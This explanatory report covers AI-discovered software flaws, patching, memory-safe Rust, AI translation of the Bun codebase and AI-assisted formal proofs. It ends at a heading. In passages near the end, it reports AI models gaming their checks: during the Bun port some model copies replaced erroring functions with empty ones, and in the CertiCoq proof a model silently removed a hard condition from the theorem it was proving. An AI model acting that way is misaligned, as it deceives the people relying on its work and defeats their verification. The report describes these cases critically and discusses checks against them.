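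According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026), Check Point, which also makes firewalls, later reported that attackers had targeted its own products from 30 October and had installed destructive tools in some cases. This is good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent attacks on its own products. By mid-November, though, ITPro could report only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

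The fear of mass break-ins was therefore exaggerated, at least for the first month. One likely reason is that most servers randomise where a program's code and data lie in memory, which an attacker has to work around separately on each machine. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* gives this protection much of the credit. The protection may not hold for long, since the security firm Trail of Bits claims to have an unpublished exploit that defeats it on standard installations. The emergency response probably helped too, because sites that were patched or offline within a day could no longer be attacked this way. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Some intrusions will come to light only later, as Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* points out.

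A flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, had a worse outcome. Researchers found it with GPT-5.6 Sol and published it on 17 July. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that attackers then installed hidden controls on vulnerable servers. The exploit worked on default installations.

On 19 November, after the October patches, the PHP project fixed 18 more flaws. Seven were critical, although those could be exploited only under unusual settings. A security firm had used AI models to find one of the critical flaws. This partly fits the hopeful argument, since the project was working through an old stock of flaws, but a month of intense worldwide attention had not been enough to fix them all.

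### The race to install a patch

The value of a patch depends on how fast owners install it compared with how fast attackers build an exploit. Suppose 10 million servers are vulnerable when the patch comes out, and owners patch half of the remaining ones every 10 days. After *t* days, 10 million × 2^(−*t*/10) servers are still vulnerable. An attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit will find 1.25 million vulnerable servers. An attacker who needs one day, as Tolmo's team did, will find about 9.3 million. AI that shortens the work from 30 days to one therefore gives the attacker more than seven times as many targets, even if it finds no new flaws.

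Owners could return to the earlier level of exposure by patching faster. They would have to halve the number of exposed servers every eight hours to leave only 1.25 million exposed after one day. A browser that updates itself may come close to that pace, but an office that tests each update before installing it will not.

Actual patching was much slower than in the example. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports an estimate from Censys, a firm that scans the internet, that PHP2Shell had exposed more than 50 million servers. Censys estimated that over half were still unpatched on 19 November, 29 days after the fix. If the number of unpatched servers had halved every 10 days, as in the example, only 13% would have remained. The Censys figure is uncertain because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number, and many servers do not reveal their version.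 ITPro quotes a researcher at the security firm Rapid7 who found that outside scans could mislead in both directions.

If the figure is roughly right, it has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps all owners are slow to patch, and the number of vulnerable servers halves about every 29 days. Of 10 million servers, only about 1,600 would then still be vulnerable after a year. Or perhaps most owners patch quickly and the others never do. If 45% never patched and the rest kept to the 10-day rate, 52% of servers would be vulnerable after 29 days, and 4.5 million would still be vulnerable after a year.

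The second explanation better fits what is known about PHP. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of installations were running versions the project no longer supported. The project released emergency fixes for three of those versions, but somebody has to know the server exists and be willing to rebuild its software. PHP also runs inside network appliances and other equipment whose owners may not know it is there, and some of that equipment has no maker left to supply an update. Faster patching would protect careful owners, but it would not help secure machines like these.

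### Which flaws can wait

Organisations cannot patch everything at once, so they have to choose what to patch first. Jay Gazlay, who leads vulnerability management at CISA, argued in October that most flaws "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk. He advised agencies to start with systems that face the internet and with flaws that someone has demonstrably exploited. He wants proof that a flaw is dangerous before he tells anyone to act.

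The record supports him, since attackers exploit only a percent or two of published flaws. Checking flaws also takes a lot of work. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security-testing company BreachLock, pointed out in a commentary for SC Media that a flaw needs to be discovered only once, but every organisation using the software must work out whether an attacker could reach it in its own systems. Sehgal sells that kind of testing, but his point is sound, and it is a good reason not to waste effort on flaws that cannot matter.

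But the record comes from a time when attackers also had to choose which flaws to work on. Suppose defenders set aside 95,000 of a year's 100,000 flaws as harmless and are right about 99.9% of them. They will have left 95 dangerous flaws unpatched. If an AI system can try to exploit a flaw for $100, it can try all 95,000 for $9.5 million, or $100,000 per success. A state could easily afford that. A criminal group could spend much less by trying only the flaws in popular products.

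Gazlay described a case that counts against his own advice. His team gave an advanced AI model a flaw that seemed only able to crash a common product, and ended up with a way to run commands on the machine. In 2024, the PHP developers had similarly put off repairing a flaw because nobody could see how to attack it. Their decision was sensible by the standards of the time but proved wrong within two years.

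One of Gazlay's two tests, whether a machine faces the internet, remains a good guide because cheap computing does not help an attacker reach a machine it has no path to. That test is less useful once an intruder is inside the network, and the hackers Dream described moved from a firewall into the internal network within hours. The other test, waiting for demonstrated exploitation, is riskier. CISA listed the PHP flaws as exploited five days after the patch and nine days after Amazon's decoy recorded the first attempt. By then, according to Dream, the hackers had been at work for three days.

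## Memory-safe languages and the translation of old code

Both PHP2Shell flaws were memory errors in an interpreter written in C, which relies on the programmer to use memory correctly. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use, while that memory is valid. It would rule out this whole class of errors, which patching removes one at a time.

Spatial memory safety means that a program stays within the bounds of each piece of memory. The home router with the unchecked 64-byte slot lacked it. Temporal memory safety means that a program never uses a piece of memory after releasing it. Suppose a web server releases the memory that held one user's session but keeps the old address and reads from that address later. By then the same memory may hold another user's password.

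### Heartbleed

In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a spatial error in the encryption library OpenSSL. A visitor's computer could check that a connection was still open by sending a short message for the server to send back. Each message included a number giving its length, but OpenSSL did not check this number against the number of bytes it had received.

Suppose a visitor sends 4 bytes but gives the length as 60,000. The server copies 60,000 bytes, starting with those four, and sends them back. The other 59,996 come from whatever lies next in its memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

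In Rust, a language designed for work that programmers used to do in C, a reference to a buffer normally carries the buffer's length, here 4. Before copying, the program compares 60,000 with 4 and stops. The visitor may crash part of the server but learns nothing. Java, Python and Go make similar checks.

A bounds check would not help if the programmer had set aside one 65,536-byte buffer and reused it for every message without erasing it. All 60,000 bytes would then lie within bounds, and the server would still send back parts of other people's messages.

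### Garbage collection, ownership and unsafe code

Java, Python and Go prevent temporal errors with garbage collection. While the program runs, a collector looks for memory that nothing refers to any more and releases only that memory. The collector uses extra memory and can interrupt the program at awkward moments, which is one reason people still write most operating systems and firmware in C or C++.

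Rust prevents the same errors before the program runs. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into instructions for the processor, requires every piece of data to have exactly one owner. The program releases the data when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the data through a reference, but the compiler rejects the program unless it can verify that the reference will expire before the data does. It also allows either several readers or a single writer at any moment. A programmer who made the session mistake in Rust would get an error message instead of a working but vulnerable server.

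These rules are too strict for some necessary work. A driver, for example, has to write to fixed addresses chosen by the hardware maker, and the compiler cannot check what is there. The programmer can put such an operation in a block marked "unsafe". According to the Rust guide on amcrypto.jp, the block permits five extra operations, such as following a bare memory address or calling a C function, while the compiler still checks everything else. The programmer then has to make sure that ordinary Rust code cannot cause a memory error by using the block. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* found unsafe code in 19% of some 127,000 published Rust packages, mostly to call code in C or other languages.

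### The 70% figure and Android's record

The common claim that 70% of serious flaws are memory errors comes mainly from two companies. Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year, and Google's Chrome team found about the same share among the browser's serious bugs in 2020. Both figures are for large products written mostly in C and C++, and the share is far lower for programs in Python or Java.

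Android is the best evidence of what happens when a large project changes language. Memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the share below 20% for the first time. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common. If the shares and the counts cover the same flaws, other kinds rose from about 70 to about 150 in the same period, perhaps because people were looking harder.

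Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also compares the number of memory flaws per line of code. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. Its 5 million lines of Rust had produced one, or 0.2 per million, and the team caught it before release. One flaw is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, which would still be some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

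A more serious doubt is that both rates include only known flaws. Researchers have searched Android's C and C++ for much longer than its Rust, and these figures predate the strongest AI tools. But the Rust code would need to contain hundreds of undiscovered flaws for the rates to be even within a factor of ten of each other.

The one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code. About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is unsafe. At the rate for C code, those lines would have produced about 200 flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that they produced so few because programmers write and review unsafe blocks with special care, and because most of the compiler's checks still apply inside them.

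Rust also seems to save Google work. Its engineers spend 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and they withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Peterson and colleagues argued that companies will not adopt security measures that slow them down, but at Google the safer language was also faster to work in.

Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. This approach works because many of the flaws in old code have usually been found and fixed, while new code adds new ones. That is a good argument against translating everything, but it is weaker now that AI systems have found 16- and 27-year-old flaws in code that experts had searched for years.

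### Why literal translation is not enough

A C program refers to a buffer by its address alone. The address doesn't show how long the buffer is, which part of the program should release it, or whether another part is changing it. A tool that translates C line by line therefore has to use bare addresses in Rust, which the compiler accepts only in unsafe blocks. The translated program compiles and behaves like the original, so it has the same flaws.

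To produce safe Rust, the translator has to recover information that the original C function leaves out. For example, a C function that copies *n* bytes from one address to another should become a Rust function that takes two buffers with known lengths, but those lengths may be recorded in another file or known only to a programmer.

DARPA's *TRACTOR* programme (Translating All C to Rust) funds work on this problem, aiming for code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. Its teams combine language models with two older methods. Static analysis examines the code without running it, for example to trace every place an address could have come from. Dynamic analysis runs the program and tracks how it uses memory. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the resulting tools and publishes the benchmarks. DARPA's programme summary gives no success rates.

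Somebody then has to check that the new program does what the old one did. The usual way is to run both on the same inputs and compare the results, but this can rarely cover every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. For small functions, a mathematical proof can show that the old and new versions agree on every input.

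The two programs should agree whenever the old one behaved correctly, but not on every input. A faithful copy of OpenSSL, for example, would answer the false 60,000-byte request with other people's data. Deciding when the old program behaved correctly may require human judgement.

Passing tests is also weak evidence that the unsafe parts are free of memory errors. Miri, a tool from the Rust project, can detect a memory error in a particular run, but according to its documentation, it cannot prove that other runs are free of them.

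### The Bun port

The largest public trial of AI code translation so far was on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner had written it in Zig, which like C leaves memory management largely to the programmer, and his team kept having to fix memory errors. In May 2026 he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is an interested party's account, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

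He first spent about three hours with the model working out how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust. Copies of the model then went through every data structure to determine how long each piece of memory had to last, information that Rust requires and the Zig code did not include. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies worked in parallel on all 1,448. One copy wrote each piece, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, checked it for mistakes.

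At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some copies dealt with them by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, until Sumner changed the instructions. After 11 days the new program passed Bun's whole test suite, about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks, on all six platforms. At list prices the computing would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

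By July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the translation had preserved an old mistake in counting positions in a list, and a wrong constant allowed the program to reach it. Rust's bounds check stopped the program before it could write past the end of the list. The Zig version would have made that write on Mac and Linux, where Sumner's team had built it without such checks.

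The translation was deliberately literal, so it contained a lot of unsafe code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the port was finished, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that programmers could remove about 9,300 of them and that about 4,000 would have to stay. It also found functions that were labelled safe but were not. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) described one that could leave the program holding a reference to memory it had already released, even though the code calling it contained no unsafe block. A mislabelled function like this is worse than an unsafe block, because a reviewer looking for memory errors starts by searching for the word "unsafe".

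In July about 4% of Bun's lines were in unsafe blocks, much the same as in Android. Bun may not match Android's good record, though, because Android's programmers chose to write each unsafe block, while many of Bun's are left over from Zig. Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the number of unsafe blocks suggests the port failed to make Bun memory-safe. That goes too far, since the compiler now checks most of a program that it previously could not check at all. Comparing the number of exploitable flaws before and after the port would settle the question, but neither Sumner nor his critics have done so.

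Kelley (2026), who created Zig, makes a better objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. Kelley points out that Bun's tests had failed to catch the bugs Sumner complained about in the old code, so passing them is weak evidence that a million new lines, which no person has fully read, are correct. The Rust compiler does provide a second check for memory errors that the Zig version lacked, but Kelley seems to be right about all other bugs. For example, if the model misunderstood a rule about which security certificates to accept, and no test covered that rule, neither the compiler nor the tests would reveal the mistake.

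Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed it by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

The first stable release came on 20 August, 98 days after the translation was finished. The team spent part of that time on new features. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) claim in *Bun 1.4* to have fixed more than 2,900 issues since the previous major version, and Sumner (2026) listed another 166 fixes in *Bun v1.4.3* in October. These totals mix old bugs, new ones and missing features, so they don't measure the quality of the translation. Shortly before the August release, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision, and most of the recent changes had come from an automated account. Bun's code may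 now be changing faster than people can understand it.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks others can do a similar port if they have an extremely thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code well, and money for computing. A volunteer-run library whose author left years ago may have none of these.

### A dollar a line

In August 2025, nine months before the Bun port, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed the Great Refactor, in which a new non-profit would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important, widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. The budget would be $100 million, or $1 a line. The US government would pay $50–75 million and industry much of the rest.

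The Bun port makes the price seem more plausible. At 31 cents a line, the computing for 100 million lines would cost about $31 million. That leaves $69 million for people, close to the 70% that IFP set aside for expert staff. Reviewing the translated code would be harder. If a reviewer can check 200 lines an hour, 100 million lines would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. A team of 50 working on nothing else would need about five and a half years, longer than the project is meant to last. The plan therefore depends on automatic checks good enough that people need to read only the most sensitive parts.

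IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. Preventing a flaw therefore saves an average of $27,000, and savings of $2 billion would require preventing about 74,000 flaws, or 0.74 per thousand lines of code. That density is plausible for neglected C, since Google (2022) reported more than one flaw per thousand lines in many of Android's C and C++ components. If attackers exploit only 0.23% of flaws, as Google's researchers found in 2026, the savings fall by about half but are still ten times the cost.

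These sums depend on people using the new libraries. IFP acknowledges that many maintainers do not know Rust and that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software. It also wants to translate libraries that are widely used and short of help but have enough tests to check a translation. Such libraries may be hard to find, because a project that is short of help probably has few tests.

IFP includes The Great Refactor in a collection of ideas that "need people to build them". It does not name a team that has taken on the project or a funder that has committed the money.

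### What a rewrite can lose

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, objects that old code contains lessons that are lost in a rewrite. A strange-looking line in a network library may be there because one maker's printers send malformed messages, and the person who discovered this may have retired without writing it down. Programmers have long warned against rewrites. Willison recalls a well-known 2000 essay in which Joel Spolsky told companies never to rewrite a large program from scratch.

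The Bun port includes a small example of such a loss. The old code ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, but its Rust replacement crashed on those files until somebody restored the old behaviour.

A literal translation keeps the strange line even if nobody remembers why it is there. Sumner chose a literal translation partly for this reason, and he could compare old and new files side by side. This only partly answers the objection to the Great Refactor, because IFP wants AI to improve the structure of the code while translating it. Safe Rust often requires some restructuring anyway, and the more a translator restructures, the more likely it is to discard something that looks pointless.

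Willison replies that AI changes the calculation. Spolsky's warning made sense when a rewrite took years, during which a company could not improve its product. If a rewrite takes days, the company can keep the old version running, send both versions the same real traffic and investigate every difference. This would recover many of the lessons in the old code, but not those about events that happen once in ten years. That is probably good enough for a web tool, but it may not be for the controller of a power station, where the cheaper measures below would be a more sensible start.

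### Protecting code that stays in C

Companies will keep running C and C++ for decades, and several methods make memory errors in it harder to exploit.

| Method | What it stops | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into safe Rust | Nearly all memory errors outside unsafe blocks | Errors in unsafe blocks and in C libraries the program still calls | A new program, good tests, maintainers who know Rust |
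| Bounds checks added by the compiler | Most reads and writes past the end of a buffer | Use of released memory | Rebuilding the program, often with notes on buffer lengths |
| Memory tagging | Most memory errors of both kinds | About one wrong access in 16 | A recent processor |
| Guard pages | Overflows that run off the end of a large buffer | Small overflows, use of released memory | A different memory allocator |

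Bounds checks probably provide the most security for the effort and slowdown involved. The programmer marks which variable holds each buffer's length, or uses standard containers that already record it, and the compiler adds the comparison that OpenSSL lacked. Google reported in 2024 that adding such checks to its C++ containers slowed its servers by about 0.3% on average, a tenth of the slowdown that Peterson and colleagues thought would deter companies.

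Memory tagging has the processor check a program's use of memory. In Arm's version, every 16-byte block of memory carries one of 16 tags, and so does every address the program uses. The processor stops the program if the tags differ. When the program releases a block, the system gives the block a new tag, so an old address will usually no longer match. An attacker who has to guess one tag succeeds about once in 16 attempts. An attacker who tried once on each of 1,000 phones would still take over about 60, but the program would crash on the other 940, and some of those phones would send the maker a report that exposes the attack. Recent Pixel phones and iPhones support tagging. CHERI processors would enforce the bounds of each pointer without relying on chance, but almost no products contain them.

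Even a project that writes new code in Rust has good reason to keep older defences such as guard pages, which are regions of inaccessible memory beside a large buffer. According to Vander Stoep, guard pages made Android's one Rust overflow impossible to exploit, because the program would have crashed as soon as the overflow reached them.

### Flaws that memory safety leaves

Suppose a C program has 20 exploitable flaws and translation removes the 14 that are memory errors. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding at least one falls from 64% to 26%. If the attacker has a 40% chance of finding each flaw, roughly Forescout's rate on old flaws, it falls only from nearly 100% to 95%. Memory safety therefore protects much more against an ordinary attacker than against one with excellent tools.

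The comparison is somewhat unfair, because memory errors tend to be the most dangerous flaws. They often let an attacker run any code, and Vander Stoep notes that attackers chain them to get past other defences. A logic error usually gives an attacker only what that part of the program could already do. One severe exception was the Log4j flaw of 2021, which let outsiders run their own code on servers around the world, even though Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language. Translation into Rust also doesn't fix a certificate company's weak key or a router whose owner has left remote administration turned on.

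Safe languages also depend on a runtime, the software that runs their programs, which is often written in C or C++. A PHP script cannot normally write outside its own data, but PHP2Shell attacked the interpreter that runs PHP scripts. Testers have found a memory flaw even in the runtime of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. About a fifth of Bun's own code was C++ before the port. Bun still runs its users' programs on JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine from Apple's Safari browser, and Sumner plans to keep that engine.

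## Proving software correct

Formal verification requires a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input, and a machine then checks that proof. It can remove any mistake that somebody can describe exactly, but each program needs its own proof, whereas a memory-safe language removes one class of mistakes from nearly every program written in it.

### A sorting function as the example

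Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. She first writes a specification, which requires that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. Then she writes the program. A simple one starts with an empty output, takes the numbers one at a time, and inserts each just before the first larger number already in the output.

Next she proves that the program meets the specification. The output starts as an empty list, which is in order. If the output is in order before an insertion, it is also in order afterwards, because everything to the left of the new number is no larger and everything to the right is larger. The output is therefore in order after any number of insertions, so the proof covers lists of every length, which no amount of testing could do. The statement "the output so far is in order" is called a loop invariant because it holds before and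 after every insertion.

Finally, she gives the proof to a proof checker, a program that accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The proof has to be in a formal language, and she usually writes it with a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq).

But a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets her specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The checker would accept a proof of that too. She needs a second clause requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the requirement about the number of times, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Even with both clauses, the specification doesn't limit how long the function may take or forbid it from sending a copy of the list to someone else.

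### Functional correctness and security

A proof of functional correctness shows that a program does what its specification describes. The program may still be insecure if its specification is insecure. If an operating system's specification lets every program read every file, a correct implementation will let a malicious browser plug-in read a pharmacist's patient records.

Security therefore needs its own theorems. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission. Confidentiality means that it cannot learn data it has no permission to read, which is harder to state because it involves comparing two runs of the machine. Suppose the runs are identical except that the secret password is "apple" in one and "tiger" in the other. Confidentiality holds if an untrusted program sees the same things in both runs, whatever the two passwords are. A tester who watches only one run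 may miss a leak because that run can look normal.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known verified system is seL4, which Peterson and colleagues used as their example. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that divides memory and processor time among programs and controls how they communicate. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, the language closest to the processor's instructions.

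An abstract specification describes what each operation of the kernel should do, and a more detailed one describes how. Proofs in Isabelle show that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows. The kernel keeps records, called capabilities, of who may use what. One typical theorem is that if no capability points to memory that is no longer valid, swapping two capabilities will not create one that does.

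*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the correctness proof rules out crashes and undefined behaviour in the C code. This includes overflows like the one in the home router's 64-byte slot. Later proofs added integrity and confidentiality.

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. A later proof connects the C code to the compiled program on some processors, which removes the need to trust the compiler there. But the processor must still behave as its mathematical description requires, and the confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing, for example when one program's work slows another down. Programs that run on seL4 can also have as many flaws as any others.

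The original proof took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of C. At that rate, verifying the 100 million lines in the Great Refactor proposal would take about 230,000 person-years. If a year of an expert's time costs $200,000, verification would cost $460 a line, compared with the $1 a line that IFP budgeted for translation. Zhang and colleagues report that the proof scripts now run to roughly 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C, and that changes to the kernel create new work for the people who maintain the scripts.

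### CompCert and verified cryptography

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. A faulty compiler can introduce a flaw into a program whose source code is correct, so a proof about source code gives more assurance when the compiler has also been proved correct.

Cryptography is perhaps the most natural use of formal verification because its functions are short and rarely change, and mathematicians have already defined what they should compute. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) mentions HACL\*, verified cryptographic code that other libraries reuse. According to slides from the developers of Lean, Microsoft is rewriting its core cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying the code as its engineers write it. The slides also describe a verified program that Amazon's cloud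 service uses to add random noise to statistics so that customers cannot work out any one person's data.

These proofs protect only the functions they cover. Heartbleed was a flaw in a cryptographic library, but it was in the code that answered messages, so a proof of the encryption code would not have caught it.

### A prover that nobody has to trust

As Tegmark and Omohundro argued, a sound checker lets people accept proofs from an author they do not trust. This makes writing proofs an unusually good task for a system that makes many mistakes.

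In logs kept by He and colleagues, their system tried 7.77 million steps on 241 theorems that it failed to prove, and Isabelle rejected 69.8% of those steps. About 60% of the errors came from citing a fact that did not exist in that part of the project. Because Isabelle rejected the faulty steps, the errors wasted only computing time.

The checker itself can have bugs, so its core is usually kept small. Lean's developers also invite outsiders to write independent checkers, and existing ones are written in C++, Rust and Lean. A false proof that exploits a bug in one checker will probably fail in another.

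### AI proofs of seL4's theorems

He and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on about 26,000 theorems from the seL4 project and tested it on others. At each position in a proof, the model suggests 128 possible next steps and Isabelle tries them. The system repairs some failed steps, discards positions that repeat earlier ones or have a counterexample, and continues from the most promising of the rest. If this search fails, the system tries to finish the proof with Sledgehammer, an older tool that calls conventional automatic provers.

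The system proved 2,167 theorems, which He and colleagues report as 77.6% of the valid ones, although their count of 692 failures implies 76%. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. But the system did best on easy theorems. It proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than 10 lines, and the theorems it proved account for just 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test.

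He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts 79.8% of their proof-writing effort. That estimate gives a one-line theorem the same weight as a hundred-line one, and nearly all of the saving comes from the 77.6% of theorems that the system proved unaided. The share of lines is a better measure of effort. If effort were proportional to lines, the saving would be 36.2%, which would reduce the 230,000 person-years to about 147,000. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because long proofs tend to require more thought per line.

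Zhang and colleagues' AutoReal-Prover is another small model. It writes a complete proof in one go, explaining each step, and gets up to 256 attempts. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) from parts of the project that the seL4 developers list as important. Of the 233 theorems in the confidentiality proofs, it proved 101.

However, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the definitions and lemmas (smaller theorems) that the human proofs had used. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 54% with this help and 23% without it. Someone proving a new theorem would first have to find the right lemmas and perhaps invent some. The two systems were also tested on different theorems, so their scores do not show which is better.

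### General coding agents

Specialised provers may already be unnecessary for much of this work. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used the general-purpose assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. They deleted the proofs from published Coq projects, kept the statements and asked the agent to write new proofs. After each failure, the agent received the error and what remained to be proved, and could retry up to 30 times.

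| Project | What the theorems concern | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Iris core | A logic for programs whose parts run at once and share memory | 4,257 of 4,257 |
| RustBelt | The safety of parts of Rust's standard library | 217 of 217 |
| reglang | Regular languages, a branch of computer science theory | 318 of 318 |
| Iris in Lean | Three files that nobody had yet carried over from Coq | 72 of 72 |

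Earlier AI systems for Coq had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests, and on reglang they proved about one in eight. The agent spent about 380 hours of model time on the Iris core, or five minutes and 21 seconds per theorem, and succeeded on the first attempt 79% of the time. Kan and colleagues did not test the agent on seL4, which uses Isabelle, but Iris is hard enough that a single theorem can take an expert days.

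Open-weight models did worse. Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 theorems in an easy sample but took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. It often failed when a proof needed more than about fifty lines.

In another project, an agent wrote a single large proof instead of many separate ones. CertiCoq is a compiler for programs written in Coq. One of its steps names every intermediate result, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) becomes "let *a* be *g*(*x*), then compute *f*(*a*)". Nobody had completed a proof that this step preserves a program's behaviour, and an earlier attempt by hand had stalled after about 1,200 lines. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 produced a proof of about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours.

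The model had a template, a 5,300-line proof about a related step, which human experts had written over several months. Paraskevopoulou told the model to follow that proof's structure, chose which part it should tackle next, and corrected its reasoning in plain English. She also repaired two commands near the end of one file. The resulting proof covers only programs that finish. The model produced a counterexample showing that the template's method for programs that run forever would not work here, but it could not find a replacement. Paraskevopoulou considers it an open question whether the approach would work without a template or an expert.

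### Whether the models had seen the answers

The proofs of seL4 and Iris have been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Kan and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet and from the projects' earlier versions. They found that its proofs differed from the published ones, apart from trivial one-line cases. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.55% of AutoReal-Prover's successful proofs differed from the published ones. These differences rule out simple copying, but a model could still have learned the main idea of a proof in training and expressed it differently.

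The evidence that the models did not simply recall memorized proofs is stronger for the small models. Mistral-7B proved none of the theorems with the same search method before He and colleagues trained it on seL4 proofs, so it had not memorized anything useful in its original training. After they trained it, it proved 69.8% of the theorems in a set drawn from parts of seL4 that were missing from its training examples.

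For large models, the best evidence comes from theorems without a published proof. The 72 Lean theorems are less convincing than they look, because the Coq version of Iris contains similar theorems with proofs, and the agent may have been translating from memory. The CertiCoq proof is better evidence, since no finished version existed in any language. The model did have access to the template, but human experts also do much of their work by adapting known methods to new cases. Memory probably helped in some of these tests, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the results.

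### Theorems that nobody has stated yet

In most of these studies, people had already decided what to prove, chosen the definitions, and divided the work into thousands of lemmas, each a manageable step from the last. Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs in Iris but kept this structure, which makes a large difference. In three files, the Lean version of Iris divides the same material into 72 theorems and the Coq version into 49. The agent's first-attempt success rate was 90% on the Lean version and 76% on the Coq version.

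A team starting with an unverified program has none of this. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe verifying Rust code used in cryptography. AI provers did well on routine steps, such as showing that the smaller of two numbers does not exceed either one. People still had to write the specifications, find the loop invariants, and decide what to assume about outside software. The paper's evidence is thin, consisting of two theorems and some informal trials. Klaus and colleagues expect the division of labour to shift as the provers improve.

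Models can already write a small program together with its proof. Yao gave GPT-5.4 a set of 423 specifications in Lean, and it solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 model calls per task. Here too, the model did not have to write the specifications itself.

Ilya Sergey's verification of part of Move, a programming language for financial contracts, gives some idea of how much time AI can save on a whole project. The Lean slides report that he produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That is about four to five times faster. Claude handled repairs and repetitive cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight. Even at five times seL4's rate, verifying 100 million lines would take 46,000 person-years.

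If AI could instead write every proof and draft every specification, people would only have to read the specifications. According to He and colleagues, seL4's simplest specification has about 3,000 lines, for some 10,000 lines of C. At that ratio, 100 million lines of code would need 30 million lines of specification. A reader who checks 200 lines an hour would need about 85 years. Noticing missing clauses would probably take longer, but even at a tenth of that speed, a team of 200 could finish in a little over four years. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that the work could become feasible, though still large, if AI took over the proofs completely.

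People would have to read carefully, because an AI prover can easily cheat by changing what it has to prove. Paraskevopoulou found that when the model could not prove that programs which run forever keep doing so, it removed the difficult condition from the theorem without telling her. She noticed only when she needed the result for the final theorem. In the sorting example, the checker would still accept a proof if the model deleted the clause about keeping the same numbers, or if it kept both clauses but changed the definition of "in order" so that every list qualifies.

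Kan and colleagues therefore added further checks on their agent. Their software rejected any attempt that dropped or altered the target theorem, added a new assumption, or used the command that makes Coq accept a claim without proof. Such checks work well when the theorem is fixed in advance, but they cannot establish whether it was the right theorem to prove.

### The flaws in lean-zip

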